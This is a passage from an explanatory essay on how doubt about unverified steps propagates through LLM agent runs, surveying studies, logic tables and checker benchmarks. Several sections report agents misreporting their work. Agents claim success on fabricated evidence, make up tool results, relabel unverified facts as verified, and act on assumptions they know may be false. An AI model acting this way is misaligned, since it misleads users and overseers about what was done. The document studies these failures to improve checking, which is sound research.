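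A developer who doesn't trust the probabilities can use labels alone and require an empty label before an agent sends money. This rule works well for one unverified exchange rate, but it doesn't detect the small doubts that add up over many steps marked T, because verified steps add nothing to a label. Detecting that risk requires probabilities, which someone has to compare with the outcomes of past runs before a gate can rely on them.

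## What agents do with their own unverified steps

Most agents have no built-in rule for propagating uncertainty. The language model reads the record and writes the next call, so the effect of a doubtful step depends on how the model tends to respond to it. The infectious view depends on the assumption that problems in one step affect the others, and all the rules depend on the assumption that someone keeps track of the doubt. Recent studies support the first assumption better than the second.

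### Ninety-five failed runs

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced errors through 95 failed runs by teams of agents, where one agent's output becomes another's input. Of these runs, 88 came from Who&When, a public collection of failed attempts at questions for AI assistants, and seven came from the MAD collection.

Anthropic's Claude, a language model, annotated the runs using a written protocol of about four pages. A separate instance read each run in full and filled in 38 fields. It looked for the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure, followed the wrong result through later steps, and searched the record for anything that contradicted that result. Every answer about a step had to cite a particular step or line so a reader could check it.

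In the Who&When runs, the errors that led to failure occurred early, at a median of 18% of the way through, and the failing output came a median of 5.5 steps later. Wrong decisions started 42% of the failures. In another 26%, an agent made something up, such as the result of a lookup it never ran. In 74 of the 95 runs, the agents kept the wrong state and reused it. Often, a wrong belief in one agent's plan went into a message to another agent, which then acted on it.

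In 68 runs (72%), the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only seven. In 60 of the 68 (88%), an agent had the evidence and did nothing with it. In 41 of these, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it. In the other 19, an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One checker, for example, noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

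Expressing doubt seldom helped. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs. In 14 other runs, an agent only voiced uncertainty, such as by writing "please verify", and nobody followed up. Agents responded to trouble in 34 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan. No response fully removed the wrong state, and only four removed part of it. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but kept the belief that caused the problem, as if the expense agent called the filing tool again with the same wrong exchange rate.

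The harness itself can also drop the information that a result is missing. In 26 of the 58 Who&When runs from the Magentic-One system, the model provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent. In 25 of those 26, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had produced.

Because all 95 runs failed, the 88% is a poor estimate of how often agents ignore contrary evidence in general. Suppose agents meet such evidence in 100 runs, act on it in 90 and succeed in all 90, but ignore it in the other ten and fail. A study of failed runs would include only those ten and find that agents ignored the evidence every time.

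The collections also date from 2025, so newer models may do better. In 92 of the runs, no action touched a shared or outside system such as a payment service. Nobody has checked whether human annotators would agree with Claude, but the human labels supplied with Who&When, which mark the decisive mistake in each run, allow a partial check. The step Claude marked as the origin of the wrong belief was within one step of that mistake in 59% of the 88 runs. It came before the mistake in 37 runs and after it in 11. An earlier origin is compatible with the labels because a wrong belief can precede the mistake it causes.

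### Coding agents that succeeded and failed

In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) also studied successes. They collected 1,794 runs (1,184 failed, 610 successful) in which seven models, each in three harnesses, attempted 89 command-line tasks. Claude drafted the annotations, and two people reviewed each failed run and settled every label. The reviewers agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.78 and 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement.

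Acting on an unverified assumption was the most common cause of the error that decided a failed run, at 30.7%. In one run, an agent tried to move into a project's folder at step 2. The command failed without printing anything, which left the step at U. The agent treated it as T and built an entire website in the wrong place. The first error message appeared at step 23.

Of the successful runs, 71% recovered from at least one error. Visible signs of error appeared about equally often in successful and failed runs (74% and 72%), so an early error is a poor predictor of how a run will end. But agents responded to at least one such sign in 92% of successful runs, and in only 37% of failed runs before recovery became impossible. This doesn't prove that responding caused the success, since an easy task makes it easier both to notice an error and to finish. The models, which include GPT-5 and Claude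 Sonnet 4, are also well behind current ones.

### Errors in memory and in chains of agents

If an agent stores an error, the error can outlast the step that produced it. In *When Errors Become Memories*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 144 conversations of 15 turns with assistants that keep notes between turns, and inserted one false statement at turn 3. A second model played the user. Each conversation continued in four versions, with the error entering the assistant's memory, the user's next question, both or neither.

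When the error entered by both routes, it raised the share of replies containing it at the next turn by 58 percentage points for the model Qwen2.5-7B and by 64 points for OLMo3-7B. By the twelfth turn after the insertion, the increases had shrunk to 4 and 7 points. The error lasted longer in the notes, where a direct question could still bring it out, so someone who read only the replies would have underestimated how long it persisted.

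Xiao and colleagues also tried repairing the Qwen conversations shortly after the insertion. Correcting the dialogue removed 27.5% of the remaining effect, correcting the memory removed 70.2%, and correcting both removed 98.3%. So an expense agent that fixes the rate in its draft report but not in its notes could bring the old rate back later. But both models are small, and the figures exclude conversations in which the error never entered the memory.

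Errors can also shrink as they pass between agents. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten topics, such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Each agent read the question and all the previous answers, then wrote its own answer. The researchers split the answers into single claims and scored them for factual inconsistency from 0 to 1.

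In chains of three agents, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last. Of the claims tracked from one agent to the next, 35.2% were errors that the second agent corrected, 19.4% were errors that it weakened, 21.3% were errors that survived, and 7.3% were errors that grew worse. But agents also deleted or changed claims that were already correct, which lowered factual accuracy from 0.789 to 0.769.

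Part of the improvement may come from the order of the models. The reported averages imply that in the main experiment GPT-5.3 always wrote the first answer and LLaMA-3-70B always wrote the third, so the effect of position can't be separated from the effect of the model. In a further test that varied the order, GPT-5.3's error was 0.418 when it came first and 0.326 or 0.338 when it came last. With the model held constant, error still fell, but by about 0.08 or 0.09 instead of the 0.15 in the main experiment.

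The topics also made errors easier to correct, because a model can check a claim about photosynthesis against what it learned in training. It can't check that way whether a payment went through this morning, so passing the record of an agent's own steps to another agent adds little unless the second agent looks for new evidence.

### Mistakes that make other mistakes more likely

An error can even affect later steps that don't use its result. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words, each with a number. At every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers then altered the model's earlier answers so that a chosen proportion were wrong, and measured its accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the new number properly, even if the previous total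 was wrong.

The models made more new errors when the history contained more errors. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning and suggest that a model trained to continue text plausibly will continue a text full of mistakes with more mistakes. Even very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, which were almost perfect at turn 100 after a corrected history, got worse as the proportion of errors rose.

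Qwen3 models that reason before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. The task was artificial and very simple, and its difficulty seems to matter. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), models that only had to add 1 at each turn did not deteriorate.

If a model conditions on its own mistakes, a bad step can affect any later step through the shared conversation, even if the later step doesn't use its result. A dependency record would miss this effect, but the weak Kleene tables would account for it. This particular argument for the weak tables largely disappears if the model reasons before each step.

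Self-conditioning also makes failures cluster in the same runs. Suppose a first step works 90% of the time, and a second works 95% of the time after a success but only 50% after a failure. The second step's overall success rate is 90.5%. Multiplying the two overall rates gives 81% for the plan, but both steps actually succeed in 0.90 × 0.95, or 85.5%, of runs.

Deleting mistakes from the record may help, since removing earlier turns reduced the effect in Sinha and colleagues' task. But *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), which studies small models that repeat a call they have just seen fail, points out that clearing the context also discards the diagnosis. Clearing it is more dangerous if the mistake has changed something outside the conversation.

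In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested how editing an agent's record affects later work, using 319 points where an agent had stored a wrong value. They froze the job, edited the record but not the stored value, and let another model continue. A truthful note that named the mistake and gave the correct value raised the share of remaining items the model got right to 66%, from 51% with an uninformative note of the same length. Rewriting the record to show that the agent had stored the correct value lowered the share to 44%, from 50% with the original record. Both edits contained the right answer, but the rewritten record hid the error, which removed the reason to go back and repair the stored value.

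### Doubts that disappear from summaries and reports

Agents on long jobs often replace their history with a summary or hand the job to another agent. If the summary drops the word "unverified", the next agent cannot tell a doubtful step from a confirmed one.

The clearest measurements come from medicine. In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) asked three language models to summarize clinical documents for a colleague taking over a patient's care, or to rewrite them in plain language for the patient. The 1,200 documents contained 9,184 phrases such as "possible pneumonia", which a program had sorted into five levels of certainty. Without special instructions, the models kept the original level less than half the time and turned roughly two in five of the phrases into definite assertions. Instructing the models to preserve uncertainty did not fully prevent this. The figures are approximate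 because human reviewers found that the program had extracted about 82% of the phrases correctly. Changes of level also include shifts between uncertain levels, such as from "probable" to "possible".

Formal expressions of doubt may survive summarization better than casual ones. In *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026), summaries of Japanese videos had fewer expressions of doubt overall and fewer conversational ones, but formal ones became more frequent. A fixed label such as "unverified" might therefore last longer than a remark that a rate "looks a bit off".

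Agents' own handoff summaries look better on a related measure. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) checked summaries written by two open-weight models for permissions and restrictions that the record didn't support. Unsupported permissions, the more dangerous kind, appeared in 0.1% of one model's summaries and 1.3% of the other's. Unsupported restrictions appeared in 1.2% and 2.4%. AI readers examined only the summaries that a set of rules had flagged, so they may have missed some. The study counted only invented statements, so it doesn't show how often summaries omit doubts such as "nobody has confirmed the rate."

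Explicit relabelling seems to be rare as well. In *Beyond Corrected Memory*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had annotators check 360 runs of agents that share information for breaches of the duties each task imposed. The annotators found breaches in 43 runs. In eight of these, an agent turned something like "unverified" into "verified", which the study calls evidence status escalation. In 29 of the 43, an agent relied on an unsupported assumption, for example by promising a shipment after the stock lookup had failed. Agents thus more often treated an unlabelled assumption as fact than upgraded a written label.

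An agent can still drop a doubt at the last stage, when it reports to the user. In *Failure as a Process*, agents claimed success on fabricated evidence in 26% of the failed runs, and in 84% of those cases the fabrication began at or after the point where the run could no longer recover. A milder failure is to leave out what went wrong. For example, a user who isn't told about a missing file will read the steps that needed it as T.

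### Do agents treat U as T?

All this evidence is consistent with agents treating unverified steps as verified. But most of it comes from failures that annotators examined in hindsight, and a fair test has to compare the same agent's behaviour under T, U and F.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*. In one of their 16 tasks, a user asks an agent to cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva, which assumes that only one reservation fits the name. They varied what the search tool returned and recorded how often the agent cancelled without asking. They tested 36 earlier agents and three of the newest models (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra).

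| What the search returned | "Only one fits" | Earlier agents acted | Newest models acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only match | T | 80% | 96–100% |
| The first match, with no warning | U | 79% | 93–100% |
| The first match, with a note that others may exist | U | 79% | 3–14% |
| The first match, with the limit stated only in the tool's description | U | 84% | 38–81% |
| One match and a count of two | F | 54% | 0% |
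| Both matches | F | 20% | 0% |

A simple ratio places an agent's treatment of U between its treatment of F and T. Let *A* be the share of runs in which it acts under each verdict:

(*A*ᵤ − *A*ғ) / (*A*ᴛ − *A*ғ)

The ratio is 1 if the agent treats U exactly like T, and 0 if it treats U like F. For the earlier agents, using the rows with the note and with both matches, it is (79 − 20)/(80 − 20), or 0.98. For the newest models it is between 0.03 and 0.15.

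The earlier agents therefore treated U as T, and ignorance doesn't explain it. When the researchers asked separately, most of these agents answered that other reservations might exist, yet most of those still cancelled in the majority of runs with the note. They also acted in 54% of runs when the count showed that the assumption was false. A prompt line restricting the agent to what the user's words authorized cut that figure to 9%, though it also made agents more hesitant when only one reservation existed. The earlier agents also didn't reliably report the problem. In a version where the action could be undone, 11 of the 12 agents that acted despite the count told the user about the second match in at most half of those runs.

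The newest models stopped treating U as T when the warning was in the search result itself. They made this mistake much more often when the warning appeared only in the tool's description. With no warning, they acted on the assumption almost every time, but the tool's description suggested that the list was complete, so an agent that trusted it had reason to mark the assumption T.

The earlier agents skipped unverified steps, which corresponds to the "irrelevant" reading of U in logic. This rule lets more unchecked steps through as plans get longer.

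It is harder to tell which rule the newest models follow, because a model that waits in this task could be using any of several. The cancellation depends on a single necessary assumption, and T ∧ U is U under the weak Kleene, strong Kleene and McCarthy tables. Following dependencies gives the same answer.

### An experiment to tell the rules apart

In their second experiment, Pakhomov and colleagues froze agents just after a database write in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. They independently varied whether the receipt reported success or failure and whether the database contained the change. Another model then finished the task.

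| | Receipt reports success | Receipt reports failure |
|---|---|---|
| The change is missing | 28% of jobs succeeded | 45% |
| The change is present | 49% | 38% |

A false receipt of either kind lowered the success rate, so these models relied on the recorded verdict. But the experiment had no receipt for U. Such a receipt could state that the request timed out and the change may or may not have taken effect.

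The rules would then give different results for the invoice plan, if the plan includes a fallback. Suppose the invoice is verified but the main exchange rate is not, and the agent has no further way to check the rate. The agent has to decide whether to file the report.

| Situation | U treated as T | Weak Kleene | Strong Kleene | Dependencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No backup rate, draft uses the main rate | File | Wait | Wait | Wait |
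| Backup rate confirmed, draft uses the backup rate | File | Wait | File | File |
| Backup rate confirmed, draft uses the main rate | File | Wait | File | Wait |

Three situations are enough to tell these four rules apart because each column has a different pattern. Strong Kleene here uses the simple formula *b* ∨ *c*, which doesn't record the rate in the draft. McCarthy's rule would look like weak Kleene if the agent tried the main source first and like strong Kleene if it tried the backup first, so the experimenter should run both orders. Versions in which the main rate is confirmed or refuted would supply the T and F baselines. With about 100 runs per situation, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 20 percentage points.

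The experimenter should score whether the agent files, not whether the rate proves correct, because an agent that files on a doubtful rate may be lucky. The experimenter should also vary where the doubt appears: in the tool's response, in the tool's description, or only in a summary from a previous agent. If an agent waits after reading the response but files after reading its own summary of it, the summary lost the doubt, and a better propagation rule would not help. If it files in both cases, the doubt reached the model but didn't change what it did.

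## How well checkers trace an error through later steps

If agents don't reliably track their own doubtful steps, a separate checker has to do it. To confine doubt to the steps it affects, the checker must work out which later steps used the doubtful result. If it can't, the safe default is the infectious rule, which leaves the whole plan unverified.

Most of the evidence concerns steps that are wrong (F), because researchers can grade a checker's answers more easily when the error is certain. However, later steps depend on an uncertain step in the same way they depend on a wrong one. For example, an amount calculated from an exchange rate depends on that rate whether the rate is wrong or only unverified.

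### Three ways to mark the steps after an error

Suppose an agent looks up an outdated exchange rate, multiplies the invoice by it without an arithmetic mistake, and then looks up the employee's bank details. Researchers mark the last two steps in three ways.

| Step | Discard the rest | Judge each step alone | Follow the premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the rate (outdated) | F | F | F |
| Multiply the invoice by the rate | no verdict | T | accumulation error |
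| Look up the bank details | no verdict | T | T |

The oldest approach is to discard every step after the first error. In the later phase of *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), a study of step-by-step checking in mathematics, people labelled each solution only up to its first wrong step. This corresponds to McCarthy's logic, in which evaluation stops at the first step that isn't T. A system that distrusts all the unlabelled steps applies the infectious rule to everything after the error, so it discards the bank details along with the amount. Such data also gives a checker no examples of how to mark a step that follows a mistake. Discarding works badly when a model can correct itself because, as *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) points out, a solution that backtracks can contain an error and still reach the right answer.

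Judging each step on its own gives the separate verdicts that the Kleene tables take as input. Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024) mostly use this method in *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*. In one of their examples, a model says that Texas has 39.53 million people and California has 39.24 million, and concludes that Texas has more. The Texas figure is wrong, but the inference counts as correct because it follows from the two figures. A whole answer counts as correct only if every relevant step is correct, which is how the strong "and" treats a failed step.

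Their benchmark also has a label close to U. Annotators compared each factual step with up to three paragraphs from Wikipedia and marked it "unsupported" if none settled whether it was true. An answer with an unsupported step does not count as fully correct, which matches how Bochvar's assertion operator treats U. Only 200 of the 1,002 answers were fully correct. Inferences that follow a faulty inference are not judged, because the benchmark treats their correctness as undefined. The labeling was hard even for people, and about 18% of the answers went into a separate set because fewer than three of the five annotators agreed on the label for at least one step.

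The remaining method uses dependencies. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) defines an accumulation error as a step that is valid in itself but rests on at least one wrong premise. The multiplication above is an accumulation error, but the bank details are not.

Other researchers also trace dependencies but mark a step wrong if it reasons correctly from an earlier mistake. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) does this because it follows the standard of competitive mathematics, where a proof earns full marks only if all of it is right. It rejects "error carried forward", the examiners' practice of giving credit for correct work on a wrong earlier answer. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) marks steps wrong while they build on a mistake and right again once the model corrects it or starts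 a sound new approach. For an agent, a separate label for correct work on a wrong input is more useful than marking the step wrong, because it shows that the step needs a new input rather than a new method.

### Linking each step to its premises

Mukherjee and colleagues call their method PARC. It works in three stages:

1. A language model reads the solution up to a given step and lists the earlier steps that the step relies on. The list should be sufficient to check the step and contain nothing unnecessary.
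2. The model checks the step's arithmetic in isolation, then checks whether the step follows from its listed premises. It doesn't see the rest of the solution.
3. A program follows the links and marks a step as an accumulation error if the step passed both checks but one of its premises is wrong.

To test it, they collected Llama 3.1 8B's solutions to problems from four sets, ranging from school arithmetic to competition mathematics. Some solutions reached the right answer and some didn't. For a third group, GPT-4o inserted an error into correct solutions and adjusted the later steps to match. OpenAI's o1-preview supplied the reference labels. Two of the researchers checked a tenth of the data and disagreed with 4 of 71 premise labels and 5 of 71 error labels.

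The larger models found most of the premises. Recall, the share of true premises that a model lists, was about 97% for Llama 3.1 70B and between 89% and 95% for Qwen 2.5 32B. Precision was lower, at 70% to 84%, because both models also listed steps that weren't premises. In a chain of ten links like the one described earlier, doubt would reach the end 74% of the time at 97% recall but only 35% of the time at 90%.

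Mukherjee and colleagues report that checking steps against their premises improved error identification by 6 to 16 percentage points compared with showing the model the whole solution. Individual results varied more widely. Qwen 2.5 72B gained 17 points on one set, while the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B lost 5 points on another. In these results for incorrect solutions to school arithmetic problems, the gain was largest for accumulation errors.

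| Model and method | Correct steps recognised | Original errors found | Accumulation errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, whole solution | 97% | 61% | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, premises | 89% | 75% | 58% |
| GPT-4o, whole solution | 96% | 48% | 13% |
| GPT-4o, premises | 94% | 55% | 45% |

The model had to choose among all the labels in a single answer when it was given the whole solution, but with premises it answered narrower questions and a program worked out the accumulation errors. The narrower questions may account for part of the gain.

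GPT-4o found 42% of accumulation errors when given the reference premises and 45% when using its own, so the source of the premises made little difference. The bottleneck was therefore finding the original errors, because a program can't pass on an error that the model has missed.

The models were also much better at finding inserted errors than natural ones. With premises, GPT-4o's accuracy on the arithmetic set was 87% for solutions with inserted errors and 65% for those with natural errors. This gap is a reason to be cautious about other results from constructed chains, including the large gains You and colleagues reported for ARES on their artificial proofs.

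All the models in this test date from 2024. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) uses a nearly identical premise prompt with GPT-5, so others have taken up the method, but the paper doesn't show how much better newer models are at it.

### Dependency links in agent runs

An agent's run contains links that a mathematical solution doesn't, such as the one between a tool call and its response. Two studies from 2026 tested whether recording links helps a checker with agent runs, and both found large gains.

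*AgentEval* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) used GPT-4o to score the steps of agents that handled customer service, data analysis and document processing. On 150 runs labelled by experts, GPT-4o found 67% of the failing steps when it judged each step independently, and 89% when it used the same scoring rules but also had the dependency links between steps. It identified the root cause correctly in 38% of cases without the links and 72% with them. Two human experts agreed on the root cause 81% of the time. The links raised recall by 15 percentage points on runs of up to three steps and by 28 points on runs of six or more.

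The method attributes a step's failure to its lowest-scoring parent if that parent also failed, and otherwise classifies the step as a root cause. By this rule, 63% of the failing steps had inherited their failure. To test the attributions, Guo and colleagues replaced the supposed root cause with a correct output in 30 runs, and the scores of later steps improved in 26 of them.

However, the judge scores most steps against the input they received. A filing tool that accurately copies a wrong amount into a report could therefore score well, and the method would then not check it for inherited failure, because it checks only steps with bad scores. PARC's last stage would mark that filing as an accumulation error. The runs were also short, averaging four to six steps.

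*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on longer runs. Its program records two kinds of link between steps. Some follow from the agent software's conventions, such as the link between a request and its response, and others connect a step to an earlier one whose content it uses. The program then picks out suspicious steps, traces each problem back to its source and forward through later steps, and asks a language model to choose the decisive error. In one run, an agent retrieved a correct table of films at step 12, left *Demon Slayer* out of a comparison at step 16, and gave the wrong count at step 19. The links showed that the error came from the agent's reading of the table rather than the table itself.

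With the model GLM-5.2, the method found the exact step in 52.7% of the 184 failed runs in Who&When, the collection that supplied most of the 95 failures described earlier. Without either set of links, it found the step in 36.4%. When Deng and colleagues kept the same candidate steps and removed only the links between them from the final decision, accuracy fell to 40.2%, so the links helped the model choose among the candidates as well as find them.

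Length remained a serious problem. In runs of 33 to 130 steps, the method found the exact step only 17.2% of the time, although it still beat the alternatives. *LongRCA Bench* (2026), a collection of 1,140 long runs, also suggests that length is a problem, since all six methods it compared did worse there than on Who&When.

A case in *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) shows why long runs are hard to check. At step 25, a booking agent settled on a plan that the airline's system didn't allow. The resulting call charged both flights at the business rate, and the $725 total exceeded the balance on a gift card. The agent blamed the payment method and spent steps 33 to 43 trying other ways to pay. Those attempts were linked to the earlier plan by a mistaken diagnosis, not by a wrong figure passed between tools, so a log of inputs and outputs could easily miss the connection. *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language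 Model Reasoning* (2026) makes a related point about written reasoning, which is that a graph of steps describes what the model wrote, not the hidden process that produced it.

### Finding the first error in a long run

Both of those studies offer little guidance on how a checker should treat a run in progress. Deng and colleagues start from runs that have already failed. Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026) included both successful and failed runs in *AgentProcessBench* and asked 20 language models to label every step. The 1,000 runs contain 8,509 steps by agents that searched the web, called software functions and dealt with simulated customers.

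The labels are +1 for a correct step that makes progress, −1 for a wrong or harmful step, and 0 for a reasonable step with little or unclear effect. After an error, every step that depends on it also gets −1 until the agent corrects the error or moves to a subtask that doesn't depend on it. Two experts labelled each run independently and agreed on 89.1% of steps, then settled the rest by discussion.

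The best checker, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning switched on, labeled 81.6% of steps correctly but found the first error (or correctly reported that there was none) in only 65.8% of runs. On the longest quarter of runs, accuracy in finding the first error fell by 10.8 to 21.7 percentage points, depending on the model, while accuracy on individual steps fell by 3.8 to 13.5 points.

The labelling rule helps explain the difference. Suppose a run has 20 steps, the first error comes at step 5, and everything afterward depends on it. A checker that places the error at step 7 gets 18 of the 20 labels right but gets the location of the first error wrong. A high score for step labels therefore doesn't prove that a checker can trace errors. The best evidence would be its accuracy on later steps that don't depend on the error, but neither of the benchmark's two main scores separates those steps from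 the others.

Fan and colleagues also tested whether the dependency rule helps a checker choose among several attempts at the same question. Each checker examined eight attempts, kept those it judged successful, and used its step labels to pick one. The table gives the share of questions for which each checker picked a correct attempt.

| Checker | With the dependency rule | Each step judged alone |
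|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 49.1% | 52.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning | 64.2% | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.5% | 52.8% |

Fan and colleagues suggest that the rule helps only when the checker can reliably identify a cascade of errors. This is plausible, because a checker that wrongly marks an early step would carry that mistake into later steps. But the percentages are all consistent with a test of 53 questions, so the differences amount to two, seven and three questions. Only the result for DeepSeek with reasoning is large enough to take seriously, and the test needs to be repeated to confirm it.

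On mathematical proofs, too, checkers are better at labelling steps as right or wrong than at finding the first error. On 1,860 steps that experts had marked for *Hard2Verify*, GPT-5 scored 86.5% for labelling steps and 70.6% for finding the first error. These scores average a checker's accuracy on correct and incorrect cases. Weaker checkers accepted almost everything. The scores of Llama 3.3 70B imply that it passed about 98% of the correct steps and caught only about 10% of the wrong ones. A system that relies on such a checker will rarely mark a step as doubtful, so it will rarely have any doubt to pass on to later steps, whatever rule it uses.

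### Product, minimum or last step

Some checkers give each step a numerical score instead of a verdict. In mathematics these are called process reward models, and they are often used to score many attempts at a problem and pick the best. This requires reducing the step scores to one score per attempt, usually by taking their product, the lowest score, or the score of the last step.

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that researchers in 2023 found little difference between using the product of the step scores and using the minimum. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) shows that the right choice depends on what the scores mean. The product or the minimum works better when a model estimates the probability that each step is correct, while the last score works better when it estimates the chance of eventually reaching the right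 answer.

Each forecast already takes the earlier steps into account. If a model gives a three-step solution a forecast of 0.8 after every step, the chance of success is 0.8. Multiplying the forecasts gives 0.51, which counts the same doubt three times. Using the last score therefore depends on the model's ability to detect that, for example, step 9 relied on a mistake in step 2. If the scores judge each step alone, the last score ignores a weak step earlier in the plan, just as the last-link rule does.

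Comparing ways to combine step scores by their final accuracy seldom produces a clear winner. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, the last score and the product came within about one point of each other on average for each of three models. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) found that the mean did slightly better than the minimum but kept the minimum because one error invalidates a proof. The maximum did badly, as one would expect, since one good step can't make up for errors elsewhere.

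*StrictPRMBench* (Zheng, 2026) tested stability instead, using seven scoring models and pools of 32 solutions to mathematical problems. Zheng replaced one solution in each pool with a copy of a solution that lacked a step, and recorded whether the system's choice changed. The choice changed most often when the system used the product of the step scores. It changed 9.6 percentage points more often than with the geometric mean (the *n*th root of the product of *n* scores), 10.1 points more than with the minimum and 12.7 points more than with the last step's score.

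This instability matters for agents because logs can be incomplete. Removing any step with a score below 1 raises the product of the remaining scores. If ten steps each score 0.98, the product is 0.82, and it rises to 0.83 if the harness fails to record one. The minimum stays at 0.98, since it changes only when the missing step scored lower than all the others. If the missing step had scored 0.60, both rules would make the incomplete plan look much safer than it is. None of the rules can detect a missing step, so a developer has to check the log against the list of steps the job requires.

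The instability barely affected accuracy on the unedited pools. With one scoring model, the product and the geometric mean each selected a correct answer for 447 of 500 school problems. On 500 harder problems, the product selected 372 correct answers and the geometric mean 369, even though the two rules selected different solutions for 216 of the problems. A solution can reach the right answer through faulty steps, so final-answer accuracy is a weak test of how well a rule handles errors.

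### Can models handle a third verdict?

All these rules assume that the checker gives U when the evidence is inconclusive. A standard test is to give the checker some premises and a claim, and ask whether the claim is True, False or Unknown. The right answer is Unknown if the premises imply neither the claim nor its negation.

*Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering* (2026) points out that a model may answer Unknown because it is unsure or overcautious, even when the premises settle the claim. Similarly, an agent's checker might answer Unknown about a payment because the log doesn't show whether it went through, or because the checker misread the page that confirms it. The checker would need more evidence in the first case and a better reading of the log in the second. The paper also notes that models can violate even the truth table for "not" when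 they judge a claim and its negation separately.

The wording of the question can also affect the answer. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) tests this by keeping the logical problem the same while adding an "Unknown" option, replacing that word with "Indeterminate", or presenting the same three answers as A, B and C. A developer who changes the wording of a checker's prompt should measure its rate of U again before relying on it.

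Agent checkers have a related weakness. In *AgentProcessBench*, steps labelled 0 were the hardest to judge, and models often labelled them +1. The label 0 includes calls that time out and actions with ambiguous results, so some of these mistakes mark an unverified step as verified. It is broader than U, though, because it also covers harmless repetition.

*PRISM* (2026), a method for choosing among mathematical solutions, gives neutral steps half credit and averages the scores of all steps. If a developer scored unverified steps that way, a ten-step plan with nine verified steps and one unverified payment would get 0.95, even if the payment were the whole purpose of the job. PRISM partly guards against this by giving more weight to a separate verdict on the final answer than to the average.

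Neural networks can learn the Kleene tables, so the tables themselves are not the obstacle. Li (2026), in *THEIA*, trained a small neural network on problems with some unknown inputs. The network had to do arithmetic, compare the result with a number, test whether it belonged to a set, and combine the two answers with a logical connective. It learned all 39 strong Kleene rules in the test with more than 99% accuracy on each, in all five training runs. A Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, learned them too.

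THEIA's problems combine the strong Kleene rules with arithmetic, where an unknown number makes the sum unknown. Similarly, in an expense report, an unknown exchange rate makes the amount unknown, but a failed invoice search still makes the plan false (F).

After every stage, Li could still detect in the network that some input was unknown, but the final verdict became clear only at the logical stage. When Li replaced one internal signal with the signal from a matching problem that had an unknown input, the verdict changed from T to U in all 4,898 "or" cases tested, so the network did use that signal to reach its verdict.

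These results don't show that a general language model can track uncertainty through a long plan. The network was 99.96% accurate in Li's 500-step test, but that test used counting that restarts after every third number. Li deliberately avoided long Kleene chains because a single F decides the result of an "and" and makes the rest of the chain irrelevant. A developer can also implement the tables in a few lines of ordinary code. The hard parts are deciding which steps are U and which later steps used them, and THEIA was given both the unknown inputs and the structure of the problem.

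### Tracing forward from a known doubt

The low scores for finding the first error overstate how hard it is to trace the effects of a step the harness already knows is doubtful, such as a payment that timed out. PARC's results suggest that models can recover most of the necessary links in short mathematical solutions. When a checker has wrongly marked a step T, however, somebody has to find the error first. This is harder than the scores suggest, because the best methods usually fail to locate the exact step in runs of more than 32 steps.

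I would therefore use the links between steps that the harness recorded to limit how far doubt spreads, as long as the harness controls what the model reads. I would put less trust in links that a model guessed. For a long run without a reliable record, the infectious rule is still the safer default.

An experiment could measure forward tracing directly. The researcher would stop an agent in a simulated environment just after an unverified step, change that step's result, and let the agent finish. Repeating this many times with both the original and the altered result would show which later steps change because of the alteration and which vary anyway. The researcher could then compare three ways of predicting the affected steps: choosing every later step, choosing those linked to the unverified step in the log, and asking a language model to choose. The most important score would be the share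 of affected steps that each method finds, grouped by distance from the unverified step.

The share of affected steps a checker finds determines whether tracing is worth the risk. Suppose 20 steps follow a doubtful one, five of them are affected, and a human review costs $10 per step. Reviewing everything costs $200. A checker that finds 90% of the affected steps, and is right about three-quarters of the steps it marks, marks six on average, which cost $60 to review. This saves $140 but misses an average of half an affected step, so tracing pays off if a missed step costs less than $280. If the checker finds only 55% of the affected steps, the break-even cost falls to about $73. A wrong line in a draft may cost less than that, but a duplicate payment to a supplier could easily cost more.

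## What tool-using systems do when a check returns "unknown"

When a check returns "unknown", the system can stop, proceed, look again, or proceed while marking the result as provisional. Each of these responses appears in systems built in the last two years, and some systems switch between them partway through a job.

### Why tools leave real unknowns

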